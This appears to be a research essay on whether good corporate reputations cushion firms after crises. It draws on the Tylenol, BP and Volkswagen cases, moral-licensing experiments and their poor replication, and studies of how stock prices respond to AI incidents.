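Johnson & Johnson, BP and Volkswagen each had a good reputation before their crises. Johnson & Johnson won back most of its customers after someone poisoned its painkillers. Volkswagen had won awards, but they gave it no visible protection after it cheated on emissions tests. Other explanations fit both cases at least as well as reputation does. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) provides the best evidence. It compares gas stations in places that had seen more or less of BP's green advertising before its 2010 oil spill.

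### The Tylenol poisonings

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's owner, Johnson & Johnson, had a well-known credo that put customers ahead of shareholders, but the brand's own reputation came mostly from doctors and pharmacists. According to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982), the company promoted Tylenol to them from 1960 and only began advertising it aggressively to the public in the mid-1970s. By 1982 it had 35% of the American painkiller market and earned an estimated 15% to 20% of the company's profits.

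Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, recalled 31 million bottles of Tylenol against the advice of government agents. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reports that drug regulators feared a recall would cause more panic, and that the FBI thought it would show terrorists they could cripple a large corporation. Tylenol's market share fell to 7%, and most users said in a poll that they probably wouldn't go back to the capsules. A year later its share was nearly 29%, more than four-fifths of the old level.

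Goodwill may have helped, but Johnson & Johnson also worked hard to win back customers. It returned capsules to the shelves in triple-sealed packages within ten weeks, and its sales staff made a million calls on doctors and pharmacists. It also gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. If customers had used them all, the coupons would have been worth $200 million, four times the after-tax cost of the recall.

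Johnson & Johnson's shareholders did worse than the comeback suggests. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that the company's loss of market value far exceeded both its direct costs and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. He attributes the excess to brand damage. In the theory he tested, a brand name guarantees quality because a company that sells bad products will lose the value of its name. Johnson & Johnson lost some of that value although it hadn't poisoned anyone. Investors may have been too pessimistic, since few people expected the brand to recover, but they didn't treat the company's good name as full protection.

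Poisoners later tampered with Tylenol again and with other painkillers. Among these later cases, Mitchell found significant stock-market losses only after the second Tylenol poisoning, in 1986. Tylenol was the leading painkiller both times, so it probably had the most to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported that surveys still showed plenty of goodwill toward the capsules in 1986. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling them anyway because it couldn't protect them well enough from tampering.

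Tylenol is an easy case for leniency because an unknown poisoner caused the crisis. In Kim's experiment about cyanide in soup, students blamed the company little whether its record was good or bad, so a less admired company might have received the same leniency in 1982. Burke's response also can't count as insurance in Godfrey's sense, because it came after the crisis.

### Johnson & Johnson's later troubles

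Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) describes Johnson & Johnson's response to the 1982 Tylenol poisonings as celebrated crisis management, but asks whether Tylenol's makers forgot the lesson. In 2009 McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that makes Tylenol, sent contractors into stores to buy up defective Motrin, another painkiller, without announcing a recall. In 2010 it recalled more than 40 children's medicines because of poor manufacturing. In 2015 it pleaded guilty to selling medicines contaminated with metal particles and agreed to pay $25 million.

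Johnson & Johnson also agreed in 2021 to pay up to $5 billion to settle claims that its marketing had helped cause the American opioid epidemic. It admitted no wrongdoing. The opioid and talc cases are harder tests of its reputation than the poisonings were, because the plaintiffs blame the company itself.

In the talc lawsuits, tens of thousands of people say that Johnson & Johnson's baby powder gave them cancer. Some accuse the company of knowing that the talc could contain asbestos. The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer. It stopped selling the powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. It tried three times to settle the claims by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy, but courts dismissed all three attempts, according to Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026).

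Bloomberg Government's *J&J Talc Jury Awards $1.56 Billion to Asbestos Cancer Victim* (2025) describes the largest award to an individual in 15 years of talc litigation. The award fits McDonnell and King's finding that juries punish admired companies more heavily once they find them liable. But a jury that believed a company had hidden asbestos in baby powder might award that much regardless of the company's reputation. Judges have overturned some awards. In March 2026 a California judge threw out $950 million in punitive damages. Mealey's *J&J Prevails In Effort To Erase $950M Punitive Damages Talc Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the family's evidence on causation but found no proof of malicious conduct.

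In July 2026, Johnson & Johnson proposed to pay $5.5 billion to settle roughly 76,000 remaining ovarian cancer claims, or about $72,000 per claim. The deal requires lawyers representing at least 95% of the claims to take part. Johnson & Johnson (2026) presents it as the end of meritless litigation, while the plaintiffs' lawyers called it "long-delayed justice", according to Law360's *J&J, Ovarian Cancer Talc Claimants Unveil $5.5B Global Deal*. Chapman (2026) reports in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* that the company's shares rose more than 2% in premarket trading the next day.

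Weak evidence explains the lower price of this deal better than the company's reputation from 1982 does. A bankruptcy judge had rejected a $9 billion plan the year before. Shortly before the new offer, the plaintiffs in two test cases had withdrawn their experts on whether talc caused the particular women's cancers, and the court had ordered the other plaintiffs to show why it shouldn't dismiss their claims. Investors were probably relieved that the deal limited what the company would pay.

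### BP and Deepwater Horizon

Between 2000 and 2008, BP told the public that it was moving "Beyond Petroleum". It adopted a green and yellow sun as its logo and advertised its efforts to reduce environmental damage. Barrage and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which a third of respondents considered BP a green brand and ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. Greenpeace and other campaigners had called the rebranding greenwashing from the start.

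BP's safety record was much worse than its image. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the next year a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. Both accidents were public knowledge, so anyone who looked could see that BP's maintenance was poor despite its good advertising.

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosions killed 11 workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil escaped. BP's share price fell 51%, from $59.50 on the day of the accident to $28.90 at the end of June. Flammer contrasts this with Exxon, whose shares slipped from $44.50 to $41.75 after its 1989 spill in Alaska and recovered within three months. Flammer suggests that investors had become less tolerant of environmental harm. BP's spill was also far larger, but Flammer doubts that this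 explains the whole difference.

The expected cost could explain much of the fall in BP's share price. By 2012 the company had spent about $22 billion on cleanup and compensation, and that year it agreed to pay another $4 billion to settle criminal charges. It later put the total cost at about $65 billion. Investors who foresaw even part of this would have sold their shares whatever they thought of BP's character. The share price also can't show how much further it might have fallen without the campaign.

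Other oil companies' shares provide a slightly better comparison, since those companies hadn't caused the spill. *The BP Oil Spill* (Heflin and Wallace, 2017) found that among companies drilling in American waters, those that had disclosed more about their environmental work lost less value. But investors had nothing to forgive these companies for, and may have used the disclosures to guess which was least likely to have the next spill or would cope best with stricter rules.

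### What BP's advertising did at the pump

Barrage and colleagues studied prices at about 5,500 gas stations in 2009 and 2010. For each station, they calculated the margin between the pump price and the local wholesale price. They compared BP stations with stations in zip codes that had no BP station, where BP's troubles were less likely to affect local competition.

From late April to mid-September 2010, the margin rose by 5.6 cents a gallon at the comparison stations but by 4.5 cents at BP's, so the spill cost BP stations about 1.1 cents a gallon. The gap was largest in May, at 2.9 cents, or roughly 18% of a typical station's markup. BP stations' sales to drivers with fleet cards, which businesses and public bodies give to their staff, also fell by about 4%. Prices had mostly recovered by the end of the year, but fleet-card sales had not.

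BP stations lost less on price where the company had advertised more before the spill, but that could be because BP had advertised most where people already liked it. To account for this, Barrage and colleagues counted the elections for mayor, governor and senator that each metropolitan area held during BP's advertising campaign. Political advertising crowds out other advertising, and the election calendar shouldn't depend on what local drivers think of BP. By this method, an extra $3.6 million of BP advertising (one standard deviation) offset 1.44 cents of the price loss, nearly all of it.

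That estimate is fragile. It is only about twice its standard error, and the estimated protection is less than half as large in the simpler comparison, which ignores elections. Each extra election was also associated with about $1.5 million less BP advertising, which seems like a lot for one election to crowd out when the average market received only $1.64 million over the whole campaign. Places with more elections may also differ in other ways, although Barrage and colleagues found no significant link between the number of elections and income, environmental attitudes or BP's local share of stations.

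Advertising made no detectable difference to fleet sales, perhaps because people who drive for work care less than other drivers about a brand's image. Stations in areas with little advertising may also have kept these customers by cutting prices further. Over the following months, BP's share of local gas stations fell by about 6% in areas with little advertising, apparently because some owners changed brands. It didn't detectably fall elsewhere. The comparison of station shares had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the result on prices.

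BP's green advertising seemed to protect its prices more in environmentally minded zip codes, where drivers might have been expected to feel most betrayed. The zip codes were scored on an index of hybrid cars, Sierra Club membership, green buildings and donations to the Green Party. Advertising for BP's convenience stores and other local services showed no such pattern, so the protection probably came from the green message and not just from familiarity with the brand. In less green zip codes, more green advertising was associated with slightly larger losses in one estimate, though only at the looser 10% significance level.

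This is evidence against a general hypocrisy penalty, since the campaign's claims and the disaster both concerned the environment. Timing may be part of the reason. The data end in December 2010, and the national commission didn't report until 2011, when it traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by BP and its contractors. Drivers were choosing where to buy gas before those findings, and Effron and Monin's experiments suggest that related good deeds help most when the facts are unclear. Barrage and colleagues think the advertising persuaded people that the spill was bad luck, but they measured prices, not beliefs, so goodwill toward BP could have had the same effect.

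### What the BP study implies for incentives

Barrage and colleagues conclude that companies may have reason to buy green advertising without doing the environmental work behind it. This is the moral hazard in Minor's model, with advertising in place of charity. They doubt that rules on truthful advertising would solve this, because a logo of a sun contains no specific claim for a regulator to check. They favor taxes and penalties, which make a company pay for the damage whether or not its customers forgive it.

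The amounts involved suggest that this incentive may be weak. Suppose a BP station sells 4,000 gallons a day. Protecting 1.44 cents a gallon for the 147 days of the main spill period would save the station about $8,500. BP would need about 425 stations in a market to recover $3.6 million of advertising this way, and independent dealers, who own or lease most American gas stations, would keep some of the savings. Insurance against angry drivers can't have been the campaign's main financial benefit unless it also prevented much larger losses later. BP presumably recovered most of the advertising's cost through gasoline sales in ordinary years.

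BP's legal and cleanup costs were also far larger than the business it lost from customers. The company therefore had strong financial reasons to prevent a blowout even if it expected drivers to forgive it. Those reasons weren't enough, perhaps because its managers thought a disaster on that scale was too unlikely to plan for.

### Volkswagen and "clean diesel"

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel". In September 2015 it ranked first among carmakers in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which select companies by their responsibility ratings. Days later the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped about half a million cars in the United States with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had been selling such cars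 for years, so its rating reflected what it claimed more than what it did.

Carberry and colleagues report that Volkswagen's share price fell 50% within a week, but closing prices for its most widely traded shares show a drop of about a third. The company lost roughly €25 billion of market value in the first two trading days, and the scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. Direct costs alone could therefore account for all of that initial loss.

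American authorities showed no obvious leniency. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, much of it to buy back or repair cars, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Nobody knows what a carmaker with a worse reputation would have paid for the same offense. Volkswagen had also misled regulators for more than a year before it confessed, which would count against any company.

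Customers were more forgiving of Volkswagen, or less interested in the scandal. The Volkswagen group sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. But it sold about four in ten of them in China, where few people drive diesel cars. It also sells cars under names such as Audi and Škoda, which some buyers may not connect with Volkswagen. So the sales figures are poor evidence that its reputation for sustainability kept customers loyal.

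The scandal also hurt Volkswagen's competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that it reduced what consumers would pay for other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 and left those manufacturers' annual sales 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. These manufacturers shared Volkswagen's reputation for German engineering and couldn't protect it by behaving well themselves. Akbar and colleagues found something similar among American companies whose competitors had scandals.

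### The contrast with General Motors

General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while someone was driving. Carberry and colleagues link the switches to 124 deaths and note that managers had known about the part for more than a decade. Yet the company's shares fell only 1.8% in the week after a federal lawsuit in April 2014.

The contrast between General Motors and Volkswagen is puzzling if investors respond to the seriousness of the harm. It also doesn't fit the finding that companies lose more for wronging customers than for wronging outsiders. Volkswagen had deceived its customers, but General Motors' customers had died in crashes. One possible explanation is the clarity of the first news reports, which Carberry and colleagues found to matter.

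Timing is a simpler explanation. General Motors had begun recalling the cars in February 2014, so the change in its share price in April excludes any reaction to what investors already knew. At that point the company had acknowledged only 13 deaths. The total of 124 came later, from a victims' compensation fund. Volkswagen's cheating surprised almost everyone, and investors learned within days that it affected millions of cars. The difference between the two share price reactions is therefore weak evidence on whether a green reputation makes punishment worse.

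### Comparing the three companies

| Crisis | Who caused it | Intent | Match between reputation and failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol, 1982 | An unknown outsider | None on the company's part | A trusted medicine became dangerous | Quick national recall and safer packaging |
| BP, 2010 | BP and its contractors | No wish to cause a spill, but decisions that added risk and saved time and money | A green image and an oil spill | Months of attempts to stop the leak, and an apology campaign |
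| Volkswagen, 2015 | Its own staff | Deliberate cheating | "Clean diesel" cars that failed to stay clean | Misleading answers to regulators, then a confession |

The Tylenol and Volkswagen cases fit the pattern in the larger studies that people excuse accidents more readily than deliberate wrongdoing. But the two cases differ in culprit, intent and response, since Johnson & Johnson was innocent and acted quickly, while Volkswagen was guilty and stalled. Even if the public did treat Johnson & Johnson better, the comparison couldn't show which of these differences mattered. The contrast can't be explained by how closely each company's reputation matched the area in which it failed, because the match was fairly close in all three cases.

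It isn't clear which company suffered the most reputational damage. Tylenol famously recovered its market share, but Johnson & Johnson is the only one of the three whose stock market losses clearly exceeded its direct costs, although it was also the only one that had done nothing wrong. BP and Volkswagen faced such large bills that any loss of goodwill is hard to see in their share prices. A writer could therefore use these cases to argue either that reputation protects companies or that it doesn't, depending on the measure chosen.

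The cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. TIME predicted in 1983 that business schools would study Burke's decision for a long time, and they have, but they would have had less reason to teach it as a model if Tylenol had disappeared. A crisis that a good reputation keeps small, such as a recall that customers forgive within a week, is even less likely to become a case study.

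A convincing answer would need a second company that had the same crisis but a different record, and no such company exists for any of the three. Barrage and colleagues came closest by comparing many places affected by the BP spill. But all BP stations shared the same safety record, and only the amount of advertising varied, so the study can show what green advertising was worth to BP after the spill, but not what a better safety record would have been worth.

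## Moral licensing inside firms

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterward. If it happens in companies, CSR could cause some of the misconduct it is supposed to insure against. Several studies of workers and executives fit this idea, but psychologists have struggled to reproduce the laboratory experiments behind it.

### Credits, credentials and consistency

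In experiments by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had just rejected openly sexist statements were more likely than others to favor a man for a job. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, describe two explanations for results like this. In the moral credits account, a good deed raises people's opinion of themselves above the level they need to feel comfortable, so they can then act selfishly and still feel comfortable. In the moral credentials account, the good deed changes how people see the later act, so someone who has just rejected sexist statements can prefer the male candidate without seeing that preference as sexist.

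Suppose a manager at a toy maker is deciding whether to ship toys before the paint tests are finished. The company's gift to a children's hospital could give the manager moral credit, because credit earned in one area can offset wrongdoing in another. But the gift wouldn't work as a credential, because it doesn't make skipping the tests look any safer. A recent safety award might work as one, because the manager could think that such a careful company isn't taking a real risk. If a test has already found lead, shipping the toys is plainly wrong and the award no longer gives the manager an excuse.

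Good deeds can also lead to more good deeds, which psychologists call moral consistency. People infer what they are like partly from what they have done, and then try to live up to it. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Consistency should be more likely after a good deed that required a sacrifice, since people learn little about themselves from an easy one.

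Unlike moral hazard, licensing doesn't depend on expecting leniency. A manager who feels licensed may skip a test even when expecting the full penalty, because skipping it no longer feels so wrong. If investors and regulators stopped being lenient with companies because of their good works, the moral hazard would disappear, but managers might still feel licensed.

### Workers who cheated a generous employer

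The best workplace evidence comes from *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), by List and Momeni, who hired more than 1,500 people for a real job. They recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks (Chicago Booth magazine), to do simple transcription with 10% of the pay upfront (Quartz). Some workers learned that the employer gave to charity on their behalf.

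List and Momeni found that introducing CSR raised the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24%. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 workers would have shirked without CSR, about 248 would do so with it. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a 20% rise among more than 3,000 workers.

The experimenters controlled who heard about the charity, so the news probably caused the extra shirking, but it is less clear why. The workers may have felt licensed to shirk, or they may have expected a charitable employer to be lenient, which would be moral hazard. In the published article, List and Momeni say only that the pattern is consistent with a model of licensing. The workers also had a brief online job with no colleagues or career to protect, and they cheated their employer rather than the public.

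Other employees have reacted in the opposite way. In three more recent experiments, people who read about their employer's environmental work gave more to charity and were more willing to volunteer outside work. People who read about environmental harm by their employer became less generous. Both results suggest that people act consistently with their employer's behavior. At least one of these experiments also used online workers, so the type of job doesn't explain the difference. The difference may come from what the researchers measured, since a person can be generous in private and still shirk at work.

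### Executives with a moral image

Ormiston and Wong (2013) applied licensing to the leaders of large companies. They predicted that CSR would earn these leaders moral credits, which they would then spend by treating employees, customers or others less ethically. They expected a stronger effect among chief executives who publicly display their morality. According to Nealon, who covered the study for the University of California, Riverside, it found that companies that had done more CSR were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, especially under chief executives who tried to project a moral image.

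The chief executive's role has possible explanations other than moral licensing. An executive who displays virtue may attract journalists looking for hypocrisy, so more of the company's misconduct comes to light. An executive who expects trouble also has reason to display virtue and spend on CSR beforehand. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* offers Enron as an example of licensing because its former chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist. But Lay could equally have given money to buy goodwill.

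*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* compares companies' social performance with the level they aspired to, and argues that managers whose company exceeds that level feel more moral and then cut CSR or tolerate more irresponsible conduct. Managers whose company falls short do the reverse, which psychologists call moral cleansing.

Errors in ratings could produce the same pattern in company data. Suppose a company's true score is always 50, but a rater gives it 60 one year by mistake. Its score will probably be closer to 50 the next year, even if its managers change nothing. The article also reports experiments, which avoid this problem and support the idea that a company's image affects how moral its managers feel. But a choice in an experiment has much smaller consequences for a manager than a real decision about pollution or safety.

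Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, studied what American companies did after their chief executives won prestigious awards, such as those from *Forbes* and *Fortune*. Between 2005 and 2022, the winners' companies caused about 14% more air pollution, measured by the cost of the damage, than similar companies did. The increase lasted up to five years. It was smaller under female chief executives, as Bouwman and Indriawan had predicted from research suggesting that women hold themselves to higher moral standards.

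These awards recognize business success, so they are a doubtful source of moral credit. The increase in pollution was also larger when shares and options made up more of the chief executive's pay. Companies that polluted more had better financial results, so an executive paid in shares had a financial reason to allow pollution even without feeling morally licensed. Bouwman and Indriawan cite evidence that mutual funds side with management more often after a chief executive wins an award. Weaker shareholder oversight would create moral hazard.

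### Generous refunds and slow recalls

A 2023 study of product recalls looked for both licensing and consistency in companies' decisions during a crisis. The researchers used recalls up to 2014 under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. They examined whether each company had recalled the product proactively or waited, and whether it compensated customers fully, with a refund or a free replacement, or only partially, for example with a repair kit or a discount on a future purchase.

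The researchers expected executives to behave consistently when a choice was easy to judge and to feel licensed when it was ambiguous. For example, outsiders can see whether customers get their money back, but they find it much harder to judge whether a recall should have come sooner, because they don't know when the company learned of the defect or how sure it was.

The results matched this prediction. Companies with strong CSR records were more likely to compensate customers fully but less likely to recall a product proactively. Both links depended on how much the product had harmed consumers and what share of the company belonged to institutional investors.

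A full refund can't make up for a slow recall if the product is dangerous. If a company sells 1,000 faulty heaters a week and waits eight weeks before recalling them, another 8,000 will reach people's homes, and a refund won't undo the fires they cause.

Kogod School of Business' *Does corporate social performance influence a firm's choice of product recall strategy?* reports that a second study found the same combination of slower announcements and fuller compensation. It interprets the pattern as strategy, since the delay softens the financial blow to shareholders and the compensation keeps customers' trust. A company that wanted goodwill at the least expense would also compensate customers generously, which they can see, while delaying the announcement, which they can't. Neither study shows what the executives were thinking, so strategy explains the results at least as well as licensing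 does.

Both studies also make it less likely that the charitable companies in Minor's study had more recalls only because they announced defects more readily. But neither appears to have separated charity from other kinds of CSR.

### The replication record

The first two meta-analyses of licensing put the average effect at 0.31 and 0.32 standard deviations. But published experiments found larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One reduced the average to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

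Individual experiments have also replicated poorly. Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories ran the same studies, reproduced Monin and Miller's result, but with an effect of 0.15 standard deviations instead of the original 0.87. Ferguson and colleagues list several other well-known findings that later researchers failed to reproduce. In one replication, participants who recalled a good deed gave more to charity, whereas the original study found that they gave less.

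Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, replicated studies in the field more systematically. They randomly selected studies that could be run online, registered their methods in advance and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing, 4% consistency and the rest no effect. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% no effect.

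If the effect sizes in these replications are about right, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting a licensing effect. So many of the studies reported one anyway that a large share of the original findings seem likely to have been flukes.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.65 when someone was watching the participants and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias lowered these estimates to 0.51 and about zero. Online participants rarely feel watched, which could explain why online replications fail even if moral licensing is real. However, the estimate for watched participants rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and after correction the effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79.

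The table converts these estimates into behavior, assuming that 20% of people would do the bad act without first doing a good one and that willingness to do it follows a bell curve.

| Evidence | Effect (standard deviations) | Share who would do the bad act |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original experiments | 0.87 | 51% |
| Many Labs replication | 0.15 | 24% |
| First two meta-analyses | 0.31 and 0.32 | 30% |
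| Kuper and Bott, after correction | −0.05 and 0.18 | 19% and 25% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, harmful acts only | 0.25 | 28% |
| Rotella and colleagues, watched, after correction | 0.51 | 37% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unwatched, after correction | −0.01 | 20% |

Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results and found reliable licensing only when people later did something harmful, such as cheating, and not when they did less good, such as giving less to charity. They had expected more licensing in the second case, because failing to do good is usually more ambiguous than doing harm. Rotella and colleagues rated the ambiguity of each act directly and found it made no difference. This is a problem for the 2023 recall study, which uses ambiguity to explain why companies with good records paid full refunds but recalled products slowly.

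### Why being watched might matter

*Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why people behave worse after a good deed mainly when others are watching. In the model, people do good partly because they care about others and partly to look good. A public good deed shows everyone that a person is fairly decent, so a later selfish act that fewer people see does less damage to the person's reputation.

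In a simplified version, suppose people's concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a good act requires a sacrifice worth 0.8, and each point of concern that observers credit them with is worth 0.4. Observers who know nothing else about a person will estimate that person's concern 0.5 points higher after a good act than after a selfish one. That difference is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the 40% of people whose concern is above 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 do the good act.

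Suppose those 40% have already given to charity in public. Observers know that their concern lies between 0.6 and 1, so a second good act raises the estimate of their concern by only 0.2 points, which is worth 0.08. Only people with concern above 0.72 now do the good act, so the share falls from 40% to 28%.

Hong, Tirole and Zhang tested their model in a laboratory, where observers rated how generous donors were and donors earned more for higher ratings. As predicted, donors gave less when fewer observers could see. But because donors were paid for higher ratings, the experiment doesn't measure how much people care about their reputation without payment.

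If this explanation is right, licensing resembles moral hazard, because people behave worse when a bad act will damage their reputation less. Licensing is clearly separate from moral hazard only when people excuse their own behavior in private, and the experimental evidence is weakest for that case.

### How much of the claim about companies survives

List and Momeni's result doesn't depend on the earlier laboratory experiments, and its size is plausible even if licensing is weak. If 20% of the workers would have shirked anyway, a 24% rise in their number equals about 0.16 standard deviations, almost the same as the Many Labs estimate. In a company of 10,000 people, that would still mean about 480 more people shirking, although supervision might prevent much of it.

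The studies of executives are harder to defend. They don't randomly assign CSR or awards, so they rely on psychological evidence to make licensing more plausible than other explanations. If the licensing effect is small, share-based pay or weaker oversight is a more likely cause of a 14% rise in pollution. Licensing might be stronger among executives because boards and journalists watch them, but a handful of small experiments is too little evidence to assume so. Companies with good records may well misbehave more in some ways, but the evidence that licensing is the main reason is weak.

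None of these studies examined safety teams or AI developers. If people tend to keep behaving well after good deeds that require sacrifice, the engineers who do a company's safety work should be less prone to licensing than colleagues who only share its good reputation. Researchers could test this by measuring whether staff outside the safety team skip more of their own checks after the company publicizes its safety record.

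## What happened to AI developers after incidents

No published study seems to test whether AI developers with good safety records suffer less after an incident. Share prices tend to fall after AI failures, but the research showing this didn't compare companies by their earlier conduct. The remaining evidence comes from a few episodes, mostly in 2026. Investors kept putting money into Anthropic that year, while some of the safety researchers who had long supported the company turned against it.

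### Share prices after AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' market value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Investors reacted most strongly to failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

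This order fits the finding that companies lose more reputation for wronging customers than for wronging outsiders. An inaccurate chatbot fails paying customers, while an unfair hiring program mostly harms job applicants, who aren't customers. Investors would then punish unfairness only lightly, leaving little for a developer's reputation for fairness to insure against. The growing losses resemble the trend Flammer found for environmental harm, but investors may not have become stricter. Losses could also grow because companies rely more on AI, so a failure threatens more revenue.

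Song and colleagues looked at each company's industry and size and at the timing and type of the failure. To test for reputational insurance, they would also have needed each company's safety record from before the failure, and probably a larger sample of failures. If returns vary as much as in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data, comparing 60 failures at companies with good records to 60 at companies without them could detect only a gap of about 1.7 percentage points or more, which is roughly 20 times the cushion that Yun found over three days.

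*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21.04% at five American companies. One large loss can distort an average of five companies. For example, if four lost 2% each and the fifth lost 97%, the average would be 21%. Companies with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without, so some may already have been in trouble. Other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days.

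### Failures that bring no visible penalty

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents to see how failures of chatbots and similar systems hurt the organizations that ran them. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases. But the review relied on public reports and judged the damage partly by press coverage, so most incidents were bound to look like reputational problems. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. In one, a factual error in a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Investors may have worried less about safety than about Google falling behind its competitors.

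In 69% of cases the organization changed nothing about how it ran the system. It patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database built from news reports. Only 48 had a formal response on record, although the database's editors began marking responses only in 2023. The study found no link between knowing which company was responsible and greater accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none. Demand for new laws was greatest after incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes.

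News articles mention some kind of action more often. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found such mentions in 6,893 of 9,705 articles about AI incidents, or 71%. Their count includes steps by courts and regulators, and they had to add a category for "avoidance and denial".

If AI developers are often not held accountable for incidents, a well-regarded developer may avoid accountability for reasons other than its record. To credit the record, a researcher would have to show that well-regarded developers avoid accountability more often than others do.

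### Studies that include an earlier record

A few studies come close to including the missing variable. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examines share prices around 31 fines for violating European data protection law and tests whether repeat offenders fared worse. It concludes that some companies and their shareholders treat a fine as just another price. But it counts each company's violations over the whole period from 2020 to 2022, so Meta is treated as having four violations at the time of its September 2021 fine, although three of the four fines came later. It also treats privacy fines as AI violations, including fines on the hotel group Accor and the supermarket chain Carrefour, so it provides little evidence about AI developers.

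Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied stock returns after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made investors more aware of both the benefits and the risks of AI. They compared companies by their ESG ratings from before the release. Over the two weeks after it, shares of companies in the bottom fifth of ratings had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about 1.0% for companies in the top fifth. Most of the gap came from the worst-rated companies, as in several of the older studies. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and the ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

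Their model offers a reason why a bad record would matter more than an excellent one. A company has an AI incident with probability

p = p₀ + ηz(1 − q)²

where *z* is how heavily it uses AI and *q* is how well it manages social risks, both from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the chance of an incident at a perfectly managed company, and η sets how much poor management adds. Poor management also raises the expected loss after an incident. Suppose a company uses AI as heavily as possible, p₀ is 1% and η is 8%. An incident costs it 2% of its value if it is perfectly managed and up to 6% if it is badly managed.

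| Quality of risk management (q) | Chance of an incident | Loss if one happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.1% | 5.2% | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.04% |

Improving management from poor to middling saves 0.20% of the company's value, but improving it from middling to good saves only 0.08%. A better-managed company has fewer and smaller incidents, so these savings don't require anyone to forgive it.

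Companies did not need to have had an AI incident to enter Ceccarelli and Wang's sample, so the results concern expected trouble more than leniency after an incident. The sample also leaves out technology companies to focus on those that use AI. Among companies with high exposure to AI, buying the worst-rated shares and betting against the best-rated ones earned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as a reward for bearing risk, but the gain could also have come from prices recovering after investors overreacted.

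Whether the company had warned investors may also matter. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Such disclosure is evidence of candor rather than care, and investors may simply have allowed for the risk beforehand.

The type of incident could also explain the result. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the listed companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A fair comparison would need disclosed and undisclosed incidents of the same type.

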